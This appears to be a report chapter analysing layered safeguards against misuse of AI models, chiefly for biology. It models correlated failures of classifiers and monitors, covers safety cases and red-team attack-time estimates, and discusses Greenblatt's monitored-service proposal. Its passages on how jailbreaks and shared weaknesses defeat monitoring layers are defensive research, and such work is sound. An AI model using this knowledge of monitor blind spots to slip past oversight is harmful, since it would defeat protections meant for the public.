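Small burdens on many users can add up to more than a rare harm. Suppose each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, a screen flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and only one exchange in ten billion is a serious attempt to make a pathogen. The screen would produce five million false alarms for each such attempt, at a cost of $25 million.

Whether that is worth paying depends on what the attempt would have done. If it had one chance in 100,000 of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, stopping it would save $100 million on average, and the screen would be well worth its cost. If it had one chance in a million, the saving would be $10 million, and the screen would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable people can disagree completely because of a probability that neither can measure. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff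 has the same difficulty whenever the harm is very rare and very large.

Anthropic defends its strict launch settings by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This argument is stronger when the burden on legitimate users is temporary. The company could loosen its classifier in August after two months of complaints, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Starting strict and relaxing later therefore makes sense when the worst outcome is irreversible, provided the company does relax.

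Blocking legitimate users can do more harm than wasting a few minutes of their time. If it delays a biologist's discovery of a treatment by a year, patients die in the meantime. These irreversible losses are hard to notice because nobody can identify the patients. A fair comparison has to include them, which makes a permanent restriction on professional research much harder to justify than a temporary one on everybody.

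The appeal to catastrophe also applies only where a catastrophe is possible. It can justify many false alarms about pathogens, but it doesn't justify as many to stop insults or misleading advertisements.

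## Whether several layers stop more than one

Each safeguard adds false alarms, so a second or third is justified only if it stops enough extra misuse. Most leading developers think it does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically combine several safeguards as "complementary layers of protection". According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed defence in depth in accounts of their safety work.

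Their argument starts from the weakness of individual safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* found in late 2025 that skilled attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. If a developer can't make any one safeguard nearly perfect, another may catch what it misses. The update describes four layers: training, controls in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. The Forum adds that layers give developers some flexibility. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably may need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

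The idea of layering protections is much older than AI. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, compared protections to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Nuclear engineers work on the same principle. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 paper on defence in depth, explains that the layers in a nuclear plant must be independent, so that one common cause cannot defeat several at once. People often forget this condition when they borrow Reason's comparison.

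### What three layers are worth

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attempts at misuse. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, or 10 times in 10,000.

Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets 5% of attempts through. Each layer misses about 5.3% of the rest, independently of the others. The general formula is

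Share that gets through = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*

where *c* is the share of attempts that the common cause lets through, *q* is each layer's miss rate on the others, and *n* is the number of layers. With three layers the result is about 5%, or 501 of the 10,000 attempts. A fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only one of those 501. *SAGE* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit: adding layers cannot guarantee a miss rate below *c*.

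Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose a tenth of attempts come from experts who beat any given layer 91% of the time, and the rest come from novices who beat it 1% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts on average, but the experts get past all three about 75% of the time.

| Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts | Share that gets past all three |
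|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.1% |
| 1% of each layer's misses have a shared cause | 0.2% |
| Half of each layer's misses have a shared cause | 5.0% |
| A tenth of attempts come from experts | 7.5% |
| All layers miss the same attempts | 10% |

The second row may be the most worrying, because a shared weakness that accounts for one miss in a hundred doubles the failure rate. A company that tests each layer separately could easily overlook that weakness.

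### Which layers fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat of their experiment with 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. Combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

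Language models share mistakes on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. A monitor bought from a competitor may therefore be less independent than the buyer expects, and the problem could grow as models improve.

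Exam questions give only indirect evidence about safeguards, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards directly on 1,119 examples of actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Some of the safeguards were language models that judged each action, and another was a set of fixed rules. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly the rate expected if their failures were independent.

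Yang also found that adding the rules to three judges helped more than adding a fourth judge. An extra set of rules made the rule layer more accurate when tested alone but caught nothing that the judges had missed, so a safeguard's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to the others. Nobody in this study was adapting to the safeguards, so the near-independence of rules and judges may not hold against a determined attacker.

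Layers can also share a planning mistake. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium flowed much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Any protection sized from that analysis would have been too weak. An AI developer runs a similar risk if it uses one list of dangerous topics to filter the training data, teach the model to refuse, train the classifier and write the test questions. If the list omits a threat, every layer may miss it and the tests will not reveal the gap.

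A classifier and a DNA supplier probably have much less in common. The classifier reads a conversation, while the supplier checks a sequence, a customer and a delivery address. Wording that causes a language model to make errors has no effect on a comparison of DNA sequences.

These layers aren't fully independent, though. A scientist at a respected institution may pass both an AI company's identity check and a supplier's, because both rely on the institution's reputation. If suppliers begin using language models to vet customers, their checks could also share some weaknesses with the AI company's monitors.

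### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

Deep Ignorance provides direct evidence about combining two layers inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, which largely removed their vulnerability to information supplied in the prompt. The combination also withstood some other attacks better than either safeguard alone, and did about as well on the remaining tests. But no combination withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt.

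That finding matters most for open-weight models. Filtering and circuit breaking covered some of each other's weaknesses, so the second layer was worth having, but it could not replace a safeguard outside the model. In other tests, including those in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), stacked filters were weaker than their individual failure rates would lead one to expect.

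### From attack time to an estimate of risk

Before releasing a model, developers need to decide whether its set of imperfect layers is good enough. They can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds, in which the developer argues either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards sufficiently control one it has.

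*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help a misuser would need. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered within a given time, and adds time for the account bans a real user would have faced.

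The next step is to estimate how many people would put up with that much extra work. The risk per year is

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the project, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time different people are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success.

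Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 50 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unprotected model, and that getting around the safeguards adds 15 weeks. If 5% of people who try would persist for 50 weeks, 10% for 35 weeks and 30% for 20 weeks, an unprotected model raises the success rate from 5% to 30%, while a protected model raises it only to 10%. The safeguards therefore prevent four-fifths of the added risk, though misuse remains possible.

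By this measure, the seven hours or so that the AI Security Institute needed to break one model's biology safeguards would barely delay a project lasting months if the same jailbreak kept working. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours. If each update forced the misuser to spend another seven hours searching, little of the working day would be left for the project. How quickly the developer blocks new jailbreaks can therefore matter more than how hard the first one was to find.

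The developer also promises to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues tested this promise by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because people needed time to finish their projects, so a month was fast enough. Anthropic's 19-day repair of Fable 5 would have met the one-month deadline, though the simulation concerned a different kind of harm.

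The calculation of risk makes six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how long a project takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests people make or their order.
- People aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

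Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false, but they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. The fourth looks especially doubtful. A model could supply an insight that a beginner would never reach, however long they worked, and the model's existence could persuade more people to try.

The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would have to change considerably to include the scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026. Clymer and colleagues say the method suits harms that require many requests over days or weeks, and they leave faster harms as an open problem. The method clearly doesn't cover a sexual image that takes one request and a few seconds to generate.

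Somebody also has to set the limit. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. The number of attempts and the damage from each are also largely expert guesses. The method is still useful for comparing safeguards, because a guess about the number of attempts affects both sides equally.

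### Selling biology separately

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed a set of layers that could work even if individual models remained easy to jailbreak. The developer would remove biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the general model's training data and check that the model knew little about the subject. If customers needed help with biology, the developer would fine-tune a copy on the removed material and offer it as a separate service.

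Customers of that service would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport. They might also pay five times the usual price, which would cover the cost of monitoring and encourage people to use the general model when they could. Several AI monitors, preferably built on different models, would look for signs of weapons work or jailbreaking. Biologists would read the most suspicious exchanges. If they found evidence of an attempt to build a weapon, the company would ban the user permanently and inform the FBI.

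Greenblatt's reason for optimism is that the monitors need to succeed only once. Suppose a misuser needs 100 answers and the monitors have just a 5% chance of catching each request. Then

Chance of catching the user = 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

In this example, human reviewers would read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests.

Like the calculation for three layers, this one relies on independence. If one misuser in ten found an approach that the monitors never recognised, the overall chance of catching a misuser would fall below 90%. The number of requests matters even more. Someone who needed only ten answers would have a 40% chance of being caught. Greenblatt assumes that a misuser would need at least hundreds, but says he is not a biosecurity expert and that the argument may depend on this assumption.

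Even if the safeguards stopped 99.4% of 200 determined misusers, about one would get through. He proposes tracking the number of investigations. If more than three were open at once, the company would have to strengthen its monitoring considerably or close the service.

Anthropic's arrangement for Fable and Mythos follows part of this logic, but the two share one set of weights, so someone who jailbreaks the public product can reach the knowledge its screen is meant to block. In Greenblatt's plan, the public model would have little of that knowledge.

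Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan would do nothing about open-weight models, and he designs a different plan for hacking. A useful general model has to be good at programming, so the developer cannot move that ability to a separate service. But thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expects a model to add harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Preventing large-scale damage may then require limiting the total number of harmful requests, and the monitors can miss some.

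### What extra layers cost

When screens fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so each added screen lowers the share of harmful outputs that get through. But each screen can also add false alarms. If three screens each block a different 0.05% of harmless exchanges, together they block 0.15%. Screens that miss the same harmful outputs often block the same harmless ones too, so a layer that is valuable because it works differently may also wrongly block a different group of users.

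Combining safeguards can also cause refusals of harmless prompts that no single safeguard would cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an old, small language model and gave it 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When they tested each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused in any of the separate tests. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which affected how the rest behaved. The prompts were deliberately awkward, so the rate for everyday requests should be much lower. The result still means that a company has to measure false alarms on the complete stack.

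More layers also make it harder to say who is responsible. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third host it and a fourth sell DNA to the person who misuses the model. Each can point to a failure by one of the others. Bengio and colleagues report that governments struggle to work out which organisation is best placed to reduce a risk, partly because the organisations share little information.

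Having several layers can also lead companies to tolerate weak ones. A developer that expects DNA suppliers to catch dangerous orders has less reason to improve its classifier, and the suppliers may assume that AI companies have already turned away most misusers. If a later layer is strong, an earlier one can get worse without anyone noticing, because no harm occurs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately, which reveals weak parts, and together, which can reveal faults that arise only when the parts interact.

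These objections are reasons to demand evidence for each added layer, though they don't show that one layer is better than several. Evidence for individual layers is still scarce. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

### Where to put the next unit of effort

A layer adds protection only by catching attempts that would get past all the others. In the example where a shared cause lets 5% through, perfecting the existing layers against everything else would achieve almost nothing, but adding an unrelated check that missed half of all attempts would cut the share that gets through to 2.5%. Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion about AI safety research, where they would often prioritize a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

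This favours steps outside the model when a company already has refusal training and several AI classifiers. Clymer and colleagues' method can include such steps, because DNA screening lowers a misuser's chance of success and a vaccine lowers the damage. A government could then compare spending on suppliers with spending on better classifiers, though only using rough estimates.

The multiplication works only if a misuser has to pass every layer, and a layer's protection also depends on its weakest provider, because people can usually choose among providers. If one AI service misses 1% of harmful requests and an equally capable rival misses 50%, a well-informed misuser would use the rival. Cutting the first service's rate to 0.5% would hardly affect that person, but bringing the rival up to the same standard would.

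Finding where more effort would help most would require following attempts across organisations. AI companies can see suspicious conversations and suppliers can see suspicious orders, but neither can usually tell which attempts got past the other. Authorised testers could measure this by making a request to a model and then ordering a harmless substitute from a supplier. This would show whether the supplier catches attempts the AI company missed or mostly stops those the AI company would have caught anyway.
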